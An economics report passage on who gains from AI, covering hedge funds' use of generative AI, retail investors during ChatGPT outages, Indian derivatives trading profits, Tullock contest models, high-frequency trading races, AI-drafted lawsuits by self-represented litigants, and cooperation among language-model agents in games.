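Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people, seldom reveal how they trade. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore inferred the funds' use of AI from changes in the shareholdings that large American investment managers have to report every quarter. The researchers gave ChatGPT transcripts of the calls in which companies discuss their results, and asked it 14 questions about each call, such as whether the company expected its revenue to change. ChatGPT answered each question with a score from −1 to 1.

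For each fund and quarter, Sheng and colleagues first measured how much of the variation in the fund's trades five ordinary facts about the companies explained, including size, profitability and changes in analysts' recommendations. They then included the 14 scores as well, and called the increase in the share of variation explained the fund's "reliance" on generative AI. They counted the fund as a user if the increase was unlikely to arise by chance.

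The sample covers 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to the third quarter of 2024. A market research firm also surveyed 33 of them, and their answers match the inferred rates of use fairly well.

| Hedge funds using generative AI | Before 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from trades | 2% | 21% | 40% | 60% |
| Reported in the survey | 6% | 21% | 33% | 63% |

Sheng and colleagues compared the returns of funds with high and low reliance before and after the third quarter of 2022, soon after developers got access to the model behind ChatGPT. Before then, reliance had no clear relation to returns. Afterwards, the more reliant funds earned higher abnormal returns (returns above what their risk would normally earn), by 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points a quarter, or about 2 to 4 points a year.

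The abstract describes this as the lead of adopters over non-adopters. More exactly, it is the difference between a fund at the 75th percentile of reliance and one at the 25th. An earlier abstract, on HKU Business School's *Generative AI and Asset Management* page, gave 3 to 5 percent.

The gains went mostly to funds that already had other advantages. Large, older and more active hedge funds earned more when they relied on AI, but small, young and less active ones did not. Funds that had advertised jobs requiring AI skills before ChatGPT's release gained 1.32 points a quarter from a one standard deviation increase in reliance, compared with 0.25 points for the others. Over 70 percent of the surveyed funds found it at least moderately challenging to fit AI tools into their work, and a similar share said the same about finding in-house expertise.

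Investment companies that don't run hedge funds, such as mutual fund managers, also used generative AI more after its release, but without a clear benefit. Their raw returns fell as their reliance rose, and only one measure of abnormal returns gave weak evidence of a gain. Stricter mandates and poorer data may explain the difference from hedge funds. Anyone could use ChatGPT, so unequal access to the model can't explain these results. They fit Arrow's argument better, since a large fund can spread the cost of data and skilled staff over more money.

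Sheng and colleagues also found that prices became more accurate. After a company reports its earnings, its share price usually drifts for weeks in the direction of its initial move, because investors absorb the news slowly. After ChatGPT became available, shares held heavily by AI-reliant hedge funds moved more in the first two days after a report and drifted less over the next sixty. This probably has little social value, because a price that becomes accurate a few weeks sooner will seldom change what a company builds. Much of the funds' gain was therefore likely a transfer from slower traders.

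Other investors also paid more to trade for a time. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, and they widen this spread when they fear that a customer knows more than they do. In 2022, spreads were wider on shares that AI-reliant hedge funds traded heavily, and the effect was seven times as large on days when companies reported earnings. By 2024, when about 60 percent of hedge funds used generative AI, the effect had disappeared.

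### Doubts about the measure

In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, a set of slides discussing an earlier version of the study, Goyal (2025) accepts the central result but criticises how the study measures reliance on ChatGPT. Adding variables to a statistical model always increases the share of variation it explains, even if the variables are useless, so every fund shows some reliance on this measure, including in years before ChatGPT existed.

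This problem is worse for funds with few holdings. On average, 14 columns of random numbers would explain about 24 percent of the variation in a fund's trades if it had 60 holdings, and about 3 percent if it had 500. The average reliance in the study is 26 points, so much of it could be noise, and a fund could score highly just because it had few holdings. Such funds may also have done well for other reasons in 2023 and 2024, when a few large technology companies led the market.

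A further test by Sheng and colleagues provides some reassurance. They selected funds that had high reliance on AI in early 2022 and also passed the statistical test for AI use, which accounts for the number of holdings. These early adopters had no clear lead beforehand but outperformed other funds afterwards.

Goyal also objects that the measure ignores direction, so a fund that sold whenever ChatGPT's scores were good would count as highly reliant. Sheng and colleagues report that trades in line with AI recommendations earned an average of 2.57 percent a quarter, while trades against them earned 0.35 percent. But they inferred the recommendations from how each fund had responded to the scores, so a fund that consistently did the opposite of what ChatGPT suggested would still count as following it.

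Goyal also argues that if ChatGPT and hedge funds both predict returns well, the funds' trades should have resembled ChatGPT's scores long before 2022, but almost none did according to the measure. Either ChatGPT or the hedge funds must have been worse at predicting than people assume. Goyal notes that funds betting both for and against shares trailed the S&P 500 index by an average of about 10 percentage points a year from 2016 to 2021. This is weak evidence of poor skill, because such funds give up part of the market's gains in exchange for lower risk.

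### The earlier lead of AI funds

Hedge funds used other forms of AI long before ChatGPT. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) finds that AI-driven funds outperformed other hedge funds at first, but that their lead then declined. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the researchers classified 7,896 American hedge funds by whether their strategy descriptions explicitly mentioned using AI to make predictions and trading signals. Before 2017, the AI funds earned about half a percentage point more per month, or roughly 6 percent a year. In later years, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from zero.

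Funds that adopted AI early lost their lead, just as other AI funds did. The monthly advantage shrank by about 0.06 percentage points a year. At that rate, a lead of half a point would disappear in a little over eight years. The lead seems to have come from AI and not just from better managers, because AI funds earned about 0.35 points a month more than other funds run by the same firm.

These results don't contradict those of Sheng and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different kinds of funds. Most of the AI funds that Chen and colleagues studied used machine learning to trade across many markets, while those in Sheng and colleagues' study picked American shares with help from a language model. The period after ChatGPT's arrival also covers only nine quarters, too short to show whether the new lead will last. The earlier decline is a good reason to expect the lead to shrink,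 especially now that most hedge funds have the same kind of tool.

The AI funds were also small. They managed about $12 billion in 2024, so even a 6 percent lead on all of it would have been worth only about $720 million a year.

*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025) reported that AI funds' returns moved together more than those of other funds, but the study's 2026 version finds that they moved together less. Both versions report the decline in performance.

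### Small investors and ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT gave small investors the kind of tool that only professionals could previously afford. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) found that a general-purpose language model could use news to predict how share prices would drift over the next day or two. To test whether small investors benefit from such tools, several researchers have studied trading during ChatGPT outages. If ChatGPT influences how people trade, their trading should change when it is unavailable.

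*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes one such study, in which Anne Chang and three colleagues had ChatGPT rate the tone of 19 years of company earnings calls, whose transcripts average about 7,000 words. Short sellers, mostly sophisticated professionals betting that prices will fall, had traded in line with these ratings for years, probably using older AI tools. Small investors began to do so almost immediately after ChatGPT's release and nearly stopped during its outages.

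That is good evidence that small investors used ChatGPT and that it changed what they bought and sold, but it doesn't show that they made more money. By the time someone has pasted in a transcript and read the answer, faster traders may already have moved the price. Xiumin Martin, one of the researchers, thinks the information gap could shrink or grow.

University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* also reports a levelling effect. After ChatGPT's release, signs of trading on superior information declined for the companies where AI was likely to help readers most. But another outage study, described by Singapore Management University, concludes that generative AI adds to institutions' advantage. It found that trading volume fell about half an hour after outages began, particularly in companies with news that day.

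Small investors may also make the same mistakes at the same time. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that their opinions diverged more during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that ChatGPT normally makes their opinions more alike. The paper attributes their synchronised trading to overreaction. If thousands of people buy a share on the same advice and its price then falls back, they lose money to whoever sold to them. In the model in *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, prices become more accurate as language models first spread, then less accurate as more users share the same errors.

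LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* summarises an experiment in which people forecast companies' earnings from either raw transcripts or AI summaries written for their level of knowledge. The summaries made forecasts 18 percent more accurate for sophisticated participants and 7 percent more accurate for the others. This widened the gap between the two groups, as in the model by Kacperczyk and colleagues.

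### Who profits from algorithmic trading in India

India's market regulator publishes unusually complete data on who gains and loses in equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or an index. Before costs, one trader's gain on such a contract is another's loss. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) gives the totals for every trader on the two main exchanges.

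| Trading profit before costs, billion rupees | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms trading with their own money | 460 | 445 |
| Foreign investment funds | 311 | 139 |
| Companies, mutual funds and others | 208 | 139 |
| Individuals | −979 | −722 |

Individuals also paid about 250 billion rupees a year in taxes, brokerage and other trading costs. In the year to March 2026, 87.7 percent of them lost money after costs. The ten most active firms earned about three quarters of the profits of all firms trading with their own money.

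Users of algorithms made 99 percent of the profits of firms trading with their own money and of foreign funds. A trader counts as a user after placing a single algorithmic order in a year, and 86 percent of foreign funds qualified, which makes the figure less striking. But only 47 percent of the firms trading with their own money qualified, so the other 53 percent made almost none of that group's profits. Fortune India reports that algorithmic trading already brought in 96 to 97 percent of both groups' profits in the year to March 2024. The News International's *High-speed traders reap $7bn profit from India's options market* puts that year's algorithmic profits at $7 billion.

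An algorithm in this sense may be a simple rule with no AI in it, and having one does not guarantee a profit. Individuals classed as algorithm users made up about 15 percent of individual traders but had about 30 percent of individuals' losses over the two years, although many were classed that way only because a broker's software had closed their positions at the end of the day. Some of the firms' profit is payment for standing ready to buy and sell at any moment, and some of it pays for the fast connections they need to keep up with each other.

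Richer individuals did better than poorer ones, but most of them still lost money. Among traders who owned no shares, 93 percent lost money over the two years, compared with 58 percent of those with shares worth more than 100 million rupees. Losses were far more unequal relative to shareholdings. In the year to March 2026, traders with incomes below 500,000 rupees lost an amount equal to 39 percent of their shareholdings, while those with incomes above 10 million rupees lost about 2 percent.

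Poorer traders lost so much partly because they traded far more relative to their wealth. Most trading in index options happened on the day they expired, when a small movement in the index can wipe out the whole stake. According to the regulator's findings, reprinted in TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), nearly 97 percent of individuals mainly bought options, a strategy with much worse results than selling them, and people with several years of experience lost about as often as others. The regulator also found that around 90 percent of those who kept trading after two straight years of losses lost again the next year.

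Better AI would probably not make many of these traders profitable, because as long as the professionals keep making money, someone has to bear the losses. An honest AI adviser could help most of them more by persuading them to stop trading.

### Fund returns and clients' returns

A hedge fund can beat the market without making its clients richer than an index fund would have. Suppose the market returns 7 percent and a hedge fund earns 10 percent before fees. The fund charges a traditional hedge fund fee of 2 percent of the money it manages and a fifth of the remaining profit. The fees come to 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 percent, leaving the clients with 6.4 percent. On $1 billion, the managers receive $36 million and the clients $64 million, which is $6 million less than the clients would have earned from an index fund with negligible fees. To match the index for its clients, the fund would have to beat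 the market by 3.75 percentage points before fees.

The 2 to 4 percent that Sheng and colleagues found is a return before fees. They calculated it from the shares that funds reported holding at the end of each quarter, so it also leaves out bets against shares and trades opened and closed within the quarter. The returns that Chen and colleagues studied are closer to what clients received, because hedge funds generally report returns to databases after deducting fees.

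Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that clients should not expect to keep a skilled manager's extra returns. Investors compete to put money into a good fund until its size or fees use up the advantage, so the gain goes to the manager. If they are right, hedge funds' gains from AI go mostly to the people who run the funds. Many of those people are already rich, so wealth still becomes more concentrated, but wealthy clients gain little from access to the funds alone. Hedge funds' clients also include pension funds, whose members are often not wealthy.

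Owners who trade with their own money don't have this problem. The Indian firms that made most of the profits have no clients to share them with, and Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund company, runs its most successful fund almost entirely for its own employees. Very rich families can similarly hire their own analysts. For a family with $1 billion, the $200,000 team in the earlier example would cost 0.02 percent of the fortune a year, instead of the hedge fund's 3.6 percent, and the family would keep nearly everything the team earned.

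## Contests, arms races and wasted effort

The Indian firms that profit most from derivatives spend part of those profits on fast connections, which they need mainly because their rivals have them. Economists call this a contest, a competition in which the parties spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize but don't make the prize bigger. In an arms race, rivals repeatedly spend to get ahead of each other, and their gains cancel out when they all do it. Total welfare in a contest depends on how much the parties use up trying to win.

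### A contest between unequal sides

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980. Two companies want the same licence, which is worth *V* to either of them. One spends *x* on its application and the other spends *y*. The first company has better AI, so each dollar it spends counts *a* times as much as a dollar of its rival's. Its chance of winning is

*ax* / (*ax* + *y*).

Each company chooses the spending that maximises its chance of winning times *V*, minus what it spends. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

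*aVy* / (*ax* + *y*)² = 1 for the first company, and *aVx* / (*ax* + *y*)² = 1 for the second.

Both equations can hold only if *x* = *y*, so the two companies spend the same amount however unequal they are. Putting *x* in place of *y* gives

*x* = *y* = *aV* / (1 + *a*)².

The table shows the results for a licence worth 100.

| Strength of the first company (*a*) | Each spends | First company wins | First company nets | Second company nets | Total |
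|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 | 4 | 68 |

When one company becomes four times as effective, total welfare rises from 50 to 68, but the weaker company's net payoff falls from 25 to 4. The weaker company spends less because each dollar now buys it less chance of winning, and the stronger one can then win most of the time while also spending less. If both become four times as effective, *a* returns to 1 and each again spends 25 and nets 25, but both now have to pay for the AI.

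They may buy it all the same. Suppose the AI costs 15.

| | First company nets | Second company nets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither buys AI | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Only the first buys it | 49 | 4 | 53 |
| Both buy it | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Each company does better by buying the AI, whatever its rival does, so both buy and both end up worse off than if the AI didn't exist. At a price between 21 and 39, however, a company gains from buying only if its rival has not bought. Whichever company can raise the money first gets the advantage, and the other has no reason to buy it too.

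Money also helps when both companies have the same AI. If the second company can afford to spend only 4, the first does best by spending 16, which wins the licence 80 percent of the time. On average, the first company then nets 64 and the second nets 16.

The model assumes that both sides value the prize equally, know each other's strength, choose their spending at the same time and care only about their average gain. It also assumes that the effort is useless to everyone else, which is often too pessimistic because a better licence application may help officials choose the better company.

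In this model, total spending is highest when the two sides are equal, so helping the weaker side catch up increases waste. Giving the second company equal AI would raise its gain from 4 to 25 but cut total welfare from 68 to 50. The finding that spending peaks when the sides are equal depends on the model, as Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) show in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, though economists often treat it as a general rule. In one of their examples, total effort rises as the sides become less equal, although it rises by less than 1 percent before the stronger side is certain to win.

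People don't always behave as the model predicts. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues had people compete in Tullock contests with unequal resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, because the disadvantaged players competed hard instead of giving up. The rise in total welfare from 50 to 68 is therefore much less certain than the harm to the weaker side.

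### Trading speed

The best-measured arms race is in financial markets. When futures on the S&P 500 share index rise in Chicago, funds in New York that track the same index are briefly too cheap. Fast traders race to buy them at the old price, and the dealers who offered that price race to withdraw it.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) trace these races to the fact that exchanges handle messages one at a time in order of arrival. Whoever is first makes a profit, even if everyone sees the news at the same moment and has identical equipment. Dealers expect to lose some of these races, so they charge all their customers slightly more to cover the losses.

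Traders spent heavily to be faster than their rivals. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a privately built $300 million cable from 2010 that cut the round trip between Chicago and New York by about 3 milliseconds. Microwave links were soon faster. Budish and colleagues found that the typical price gap between futures traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011. They also found that the typical profit from each gap hardly changed, so faster equipment affected who made the profit but not how large it was.

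Ordinary market data show only successful trades, so for a long time nobody could count the races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange from 2015, including the failed ones, which show who lost. It finds 537 races a day for the average FTSE 100 share, or about one a minute. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading in these shares, although the average race was worth only about £2.

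Six firms accounted for 82 percent of race winners and 87 percent of race losers. Firms outside the top six provided 58 percent of the outdated offers that racers picked off, but picked off only about 20 percent themselves. Money therefore flowed from slower firms to faster ones, and from ordinary investors to both.

Aquilina and colleagues put the cost to investors at 0.0042% of the value traded, or just 42 cents on a $10,000 trade. Across the world's stock markets, this adds up to about $5 billion a year. That $5 billion is the prize firms compete for, and the waste is what they spend trying to win it. In a Tullock contest, *n* equal rivals together spend a fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, so six would spend about $4.2 billion. This is only a rough guide, because a slightly faster firm wins a real race nearly every time, whereas a slight advantage in Tullock's model raises the chance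 of winning only slightly.

Language models answer far too slowly to compete in these races. But the example is relevant to strategic AI because equipment that gave its first buyers an advantage became a cost of staying in business once their rivals had it.

### Financial expertise

Some arms races do harm beyond wasting what the rivals spend. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) models traders who invest in judging what assets are worth. An asset is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140 to its seller. The buyer values it at 40 more than the seller does and makes one final offer.

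If neither side knows the true value, the buyer offers the average, 100. The seller accepts, and the buyer gets the whole surplus of 40. If the seller instead has enough expertise to guess the value correctly 75 percent of the time, a seller who believes the value is high expects it to be 0.75 × 140 + 0.25 × 60 = 120 and will refuse anything less. The buyer can offer 120, which the seller always accepts, or 80, which the seller accepts only if they believe the value is low. Either offer gives the buyer an expected gain of 20. Glode and colleagues assume that the buyer then chooses the higher price, which leaves 20 for the seller.

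The seller gains 20 from expertise without acting on it, because the buyer pays extra so that the seller won't refuse. If the seller had any more expertise, the buyer would switch to the low offer and the seller would gain nothing, so traders have no reason to go beyond 75 percent accuracy.

Each trader is a buyer half the time and a seller the other half. Let *e* be how far a trader's accuracy exceeds 50 percent, written as a fraction, and suppose expertise costs 64*e*² per trade. Accuracy of 75 percent then costs 4.

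| | First trader's average gain | Second trader's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is an expert | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Only the first is an expert | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Both are experts | 16 | 16 | 32 |

As with the licence, both traders invest and both end up worse off. The danger is greater when the asset's value becomes more uncertain. Suppose a crisis makes the two possible values 40 and 160. An expert seller who believes the value is high now wants 130, but offering that much would give the buyer an expected gain of only 10. The buyer instead offers 70, for an expected gain of 20. Sellers who believe the value is high refuse, so half of all sales fail. If neither side had any expertise, every sale would still go through.

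In this example, traders will choose 75 percent accuracy despite the risk of such a crisis, as long as crises affect fewer than about 8 percent of trades. If AI made expertise free, that limit would rise to 25 percent, because traders would accept more frequent crises to keep their bargaining advantage. Free expertise would save each trader the 4 they spend on it, but could make the market more fragile.

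Glode and colleagues assume that expertise has no social value, though they acknowledge that real expertise does, for instance by helping to spread risk and direct investment. They also assume that traders can't quickly reduce their expertise in a crisis. A firm can switch off an AI system in a moment, but it would struggle to prove to a nervous buyer that it had done so.

### Why repeat players win in court

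Lawyers can cancel each other out in the same way. Glode and colleagues cite a 1993 study of labour arbitration by Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom, which found that lawyers made no difference to the outcome when both sides had one. A party without a lawyer did much worse if the other side had one.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that the wealthier side also has advantages that a good lawyer for the other side can't remove. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and landlords, who go to court often, from "one-shotters", such as accident victims and tenants, who may go once in a lifetime. Repeat players write the contract before any dispute arises, keep specialists on hand, know the court's staff and have a reputation for fighting. They can take risks in a single case because they have hundreds of others, and they can settle cases that might set a bad precedent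 for them and fight those that might set a good one.

In Tullock's model, this interest in precedent affects both spending and the odds of winning. Suppose a tenant and a landlord are equally good at litigation, and winning is worth 100 to the tenant. Winning is worth 400 to the landlord because the ruling will also apply to the landlord's other leases. The landlord will spend 64 and the tenant 16, and the landlord will win 80 percent of the time. Giving both of them the same AI would not change this. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) notes that greater strength can make up for a smaller stake. If AI made each unit of the tenant's spending four times as effective as the landlord's, each would win half the time, but their combined spending would rise from 80 to 125.

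AI can supply some of the advantages of Galanter's repeat players, such as legal knowledge and well-drafted documents, but it doesn't let a tenant write the lease or spread the risk over many cases.

Frazier (2026) warns in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* that justice may come to favour whoever has the largest AI budget. Tenants without lawyers face landlords who have them. Large law firms are developing their own AI systems, while people without lawyers are still unsure whether they may use AI at all. Frazier's evidence of unequal results mostly concerns lawyers rather than AI, such as the finding that having a lawyer lowers an immigrant's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points.

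One of Frazier's examples supports a more hopeful view. In a study by Julian Nyarko at Stanford, law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75 percent of the time. If ordinary subscriptions provide advice of that quality, a tenant gains far more from AI than a landlord who already has a lawyer. In the licence example, *a* might then fall from 4 to 2, which would raise the weaker side's gain from 4 to 11.

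AI could also help the two sides settle instead of going to court. With equal stakes and *a* = 4, the stronger side expects to net 64 from a lawsuit over 100 and the weaker side 4. Settling saves the 32 they would have spent on the case. If they split that equally, the stronger side gets 80 and the weaker side 20. But if each side believes it is the stronger one, each will demand at least 64 of the 100, so they can't settle. Unbiased AI forecasts would make settlement easier, while forecasts that gave both sides excellent odds would make it harder.

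### People who represent themselves

American federal courts provide early evidence of what happens when people without lawyers get AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in roughly 11 percent of cases, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 percent. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490.

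The growth was in civil rights, consumer credit and other cases where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, with almost none in patent or securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1 percent of those filed in 2023 and 18 percent of those filed in early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved it, but say the trend is hard to explain otherwise. The timing and types of case fit their explanation.

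AI has not yet made self-represented litigants more likely to win. According to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60 percent of self-represented cases before AI and 63 percent afterwards. Settlements rose from roughly 20 percent to 23 percent, and people without lawyers still won fewer than 1 percent of cases. Even if success rates stayed the same, nearly twice as many cases would mean many more people getting a settlement or a win.

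*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints filed by people without lawyers since ChatGPT's release. Those that showed signs of AI drafting cited more legal authorities but did worse than the others.

| Outcome | Signs of AI drafting | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39% |
| Plaintiff won | 6.4% | 8.4% |

These win rates are much higher than the rate Shah and Levy found, probably because the two studies count wins among different sets of cases.

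The comparison doesn't show that AI harms a case, because AI may also lead more people with weak claims to sue. Suppose 1,000 people would have sued anyway, and AI raises their success rate from 8 to 9 percent. If another 1,000 people with weaker claims sue because of AI, and 4 percent of them succeed, the average falls to 6.5 percent although nobody's chances got worse. Consistent with this, Cohen-Sasson found that first-time plaintiffs were more common among the AI-drafted complaints. But AI may still harm some cases. Lawyers who spoke to Lee (2026) for *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* said that some suits against mortgage companies relied on invented citations and long-discredited arguments. These lawyers aren't neutral, but anyone can check whether a citation is real.

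Even a weak lawsuit can give the plaintiff some bargaining power. Filing in federal court costs $405, and AI can write the complaint for a few dollars. If a company's lawyers charge $5,000 to respond, the company may prefer to settle for $2,000. A company that faces hundreds of such suits has good reason to refuse, since settling one would encourage more. AI can also make the company's responses cheaper.

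It is unclear how much of this helps poor people. Cohen-Sasson notes that the increase doesn't closely match the groups with the least money. It also consists almost entirely of people bringing cases. According to Shah and Levy, the number of cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, while the number in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly. Tenants facing eviction and people sued over debts are defendants, usually in state courts, where AI use has also spread. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, not counting debt collection cases. That figure also covers people who sue and doesn't measure whether defendants can defend themselves.

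Cheaper filings also burden the courts, which Tullock's model leaves out. If AI cuts the cost of producing a page to a quarter, each side in an equal contest still spends 25 but files four times as many pages, and the court has to read them all. In federal cases involving someone without a lawyer, Shah and Levy found 38 percent more docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, per case in the first 180 days than before AI. Because there were also more cases, the total for each court rose by 158 percent. Cases were not taking longer to finish, but only Congress can create more federal judgeships.

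### Cooperation between capable agents

In some dealings, better strategy can greatly increase the total gain. Suppose two firms share a warehouse and each month either keep to their agreement or cheat. If both keep to it, each gains 30. If one cheats, it gains 40 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gains 10. Cheating always earns more within a single month, but a firm that cheats may lose the other's cooperation for good. As with sellers that collude on prices, keeping to the agreement is worthwhile only for a firm that cares enough about later gains. Here, the firm must value a dollar next month at at least a third of a dollar now.

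In a 2019 study, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested whether intelligence helps people cooperate in games like this. They grouped participants by their scores on a reasoning test. The groups cooperated about equally at first, but with experience the high-scoring groups cooperated far more than the low-scoring ones. In a later experiment, they compared separate groups with mixed ones. Low scorers earned more in mixed groups, high scorers earned less, and average earnings were higher. High scorers also punished cheating more harshly in mixed groups. Unequal ability therefore helped the weaker side, the opposite of what happens in a contest.

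Stronger AI models don't reliably cooperate more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that leading models play competitive games in similar ways but cooperate at rates that differ by up to a factor of 48. A model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, its generation or whether it reasons before answering. Models that cooperate more don't demand less when they bargain, so a user can have a cooperative agent without giving up a good price.

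More reasoning can reduce cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models contributed less in public goods games, in which everyone benefits from a common fund but each player saves money by letting others pay. Longer memory has mixed effects. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma, a game like the warehouse example. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it could see one earlier round, but 25 percent of the time when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time with either amount of memory. Both models answered without a reasoning step. A rival can exploit an agent that never responds to cheating, so constant cooperation isn't necessarily a sign of skill.

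Instructions can greatly change how AI agents treat each other. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), five small models earned energy by answering questions and spent it on every token they produced. When told to maximise the group's energy instead of their own, the agents began donating energy to others that had run out, and sometimes shut down as a result. The two largest models spent more than they earned under either instruction. A real principal will usually tell an agent to pursue the principal's own interests, so such generosity may be rare in business.

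Intelligence may also help less when resources are scarce. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them at once. When it could serve fewer than about half of them, groups that had different models and could learn overloaded it more often than a simple random rule did, but they overloaded it less often when it could serve more.

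All seven agents ran on very small and old models, and "intelligence" here means variety and a simple learning rule added from outside, not better reasoning. The random rule also had an unfair advantage because Johnson set it to use the resource at exactly the average rate the resource could bear, while the other agents weren't given its capacity. Johnson mentions a separate test in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones, but the main experiment provides little evidence about today's strongest agents.

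Even capable agents may not cooperate if one of them takes too much of the gain. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resource Allocation under Institutional Asymmetry* (Castaño-Yepes, Herrera and Parra-Domínguez, 2026) shows that sharing a resource can be best for two parties together and still fail because the disadvantaged one does better by leaving. In the warehouse example, an agent that bargains for 52 of the 60 leaves its partner with 8, less than the 10 the partner would get if the arrangement broke down. Cooperation can also hurt outsiders, as when pricing agents keep prices high for customers.

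### Who has the capability and what they use it for

The table combines the report's examples of division, contest and cooperation. Each cell gives the two sides' gains and their total before either pays for AI. "A few" means only the first side has a capable agent. The division example is the machine sale, where a better agent raises its user's share from 50 to 60 percent. The contest example is the licence, with *a* = 4. The cooperation example is the shared warehouse, assuming the firms can't sustain their agreement without capable agents, though in practice people often do.

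Giving everyone the capability that a few already have restores an even split in the first two games. It leaves the total unchanged in the machine sale and lowers it by 18 in the licence contest. In the warehouse, it could raise the total by 20 or lower it by 40, depending on how the agents behave. Many real disputes combine these games. A lawsuit, for example, is a contest until the parties decide to settle, and then they divide what they save by settling.

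| Who has the capability | Division: machine sale | Contest: licence | Cooperation: warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 + 20 = 40 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| A few | 24 + 16 = 40 | 64 + 4 = 68 | 40 + 0 = 40 if the capable side cheats; 30 + 30 = 60 if it gets the other to cooperate |
| Everyone | 20 + 20 = 40 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 30 + 30 = 60 if the agents cooperate; 10 + 10 = 20 if they don't |

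## How a yearly advantage becomes lasting wealth

A better deal or a better trade makes someone richer this year. Whether it still matters in thirty years depends on what happens to the money afterwards. Economists describe this with a law of motion, an equation for how wealth changes from one year to the next:

change in wealth = *r* × *W* + *y* − *c* − *T*.

Here *W* is wealth, *r* is the rate of return on it, *y* is wages and any other income that doesn't come from wealth, *c* is spending and *T* is tax. Strategic AI can affect every term. A trading system may raise *r*, help with a salary negotiation may raise *y*, a shopping agent may lower *c* and a tax adviser may lower *T*.

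Suppose an AI agent gets a family better deals worth $1,000 a year. If the family spends the money, it lives a little better but gets no wealthier. If it invests the money at 5 percent, it has about $70,000 more after 30 years. Now suppose the advantage halves every three years, as other people get equally good agents. The family then gains only about $4,300 in total, but if it invests every dollar, that grows to about $16,000 after 30 years.

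### A lead that lasts and a lead that fades

AI can have a larger effect if it raises the rate of return on a whole fortune. Take two investors who start with the same amount and reinvest everything, one of whom earns a higher return. With continuous compounding, the ratio of their fortunes is *e* raised to the power of the accumulated lead. A lead of 3 points a year adds up to 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 over 30 years, and *e*^0.9 is about 2.46. If the lead starts at 3 points but halves every three years, it adds up to only

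0.03 × 3 / ln 2 ≈ 0.13,

and *e*^0.13 is about 1.14.

| Lead at the start | What happens to it | Relative wealth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Permanent | 2.46 |
| 3 points | Halves every ten years | 1.46 |
| 3 points | Halves every three years | 1.14 |
| 10 points | Halves every three years | 1.54 |
| 1.5 points | Permanent | 1.57 |
| 3 points | Halves every three years, then returns to 3 points | 1.91 |

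A permanent lead of 1.5 points is worth slightly more than a lead of 10 points that halves every three years. How long a lead lasts therefore matters more than its initial size. A lead that starts at 6 points and shrinks steadily to nothing over eight years, roughly as the early AI hedge funds' lead did, multiplies relative wealth by about 1.27.

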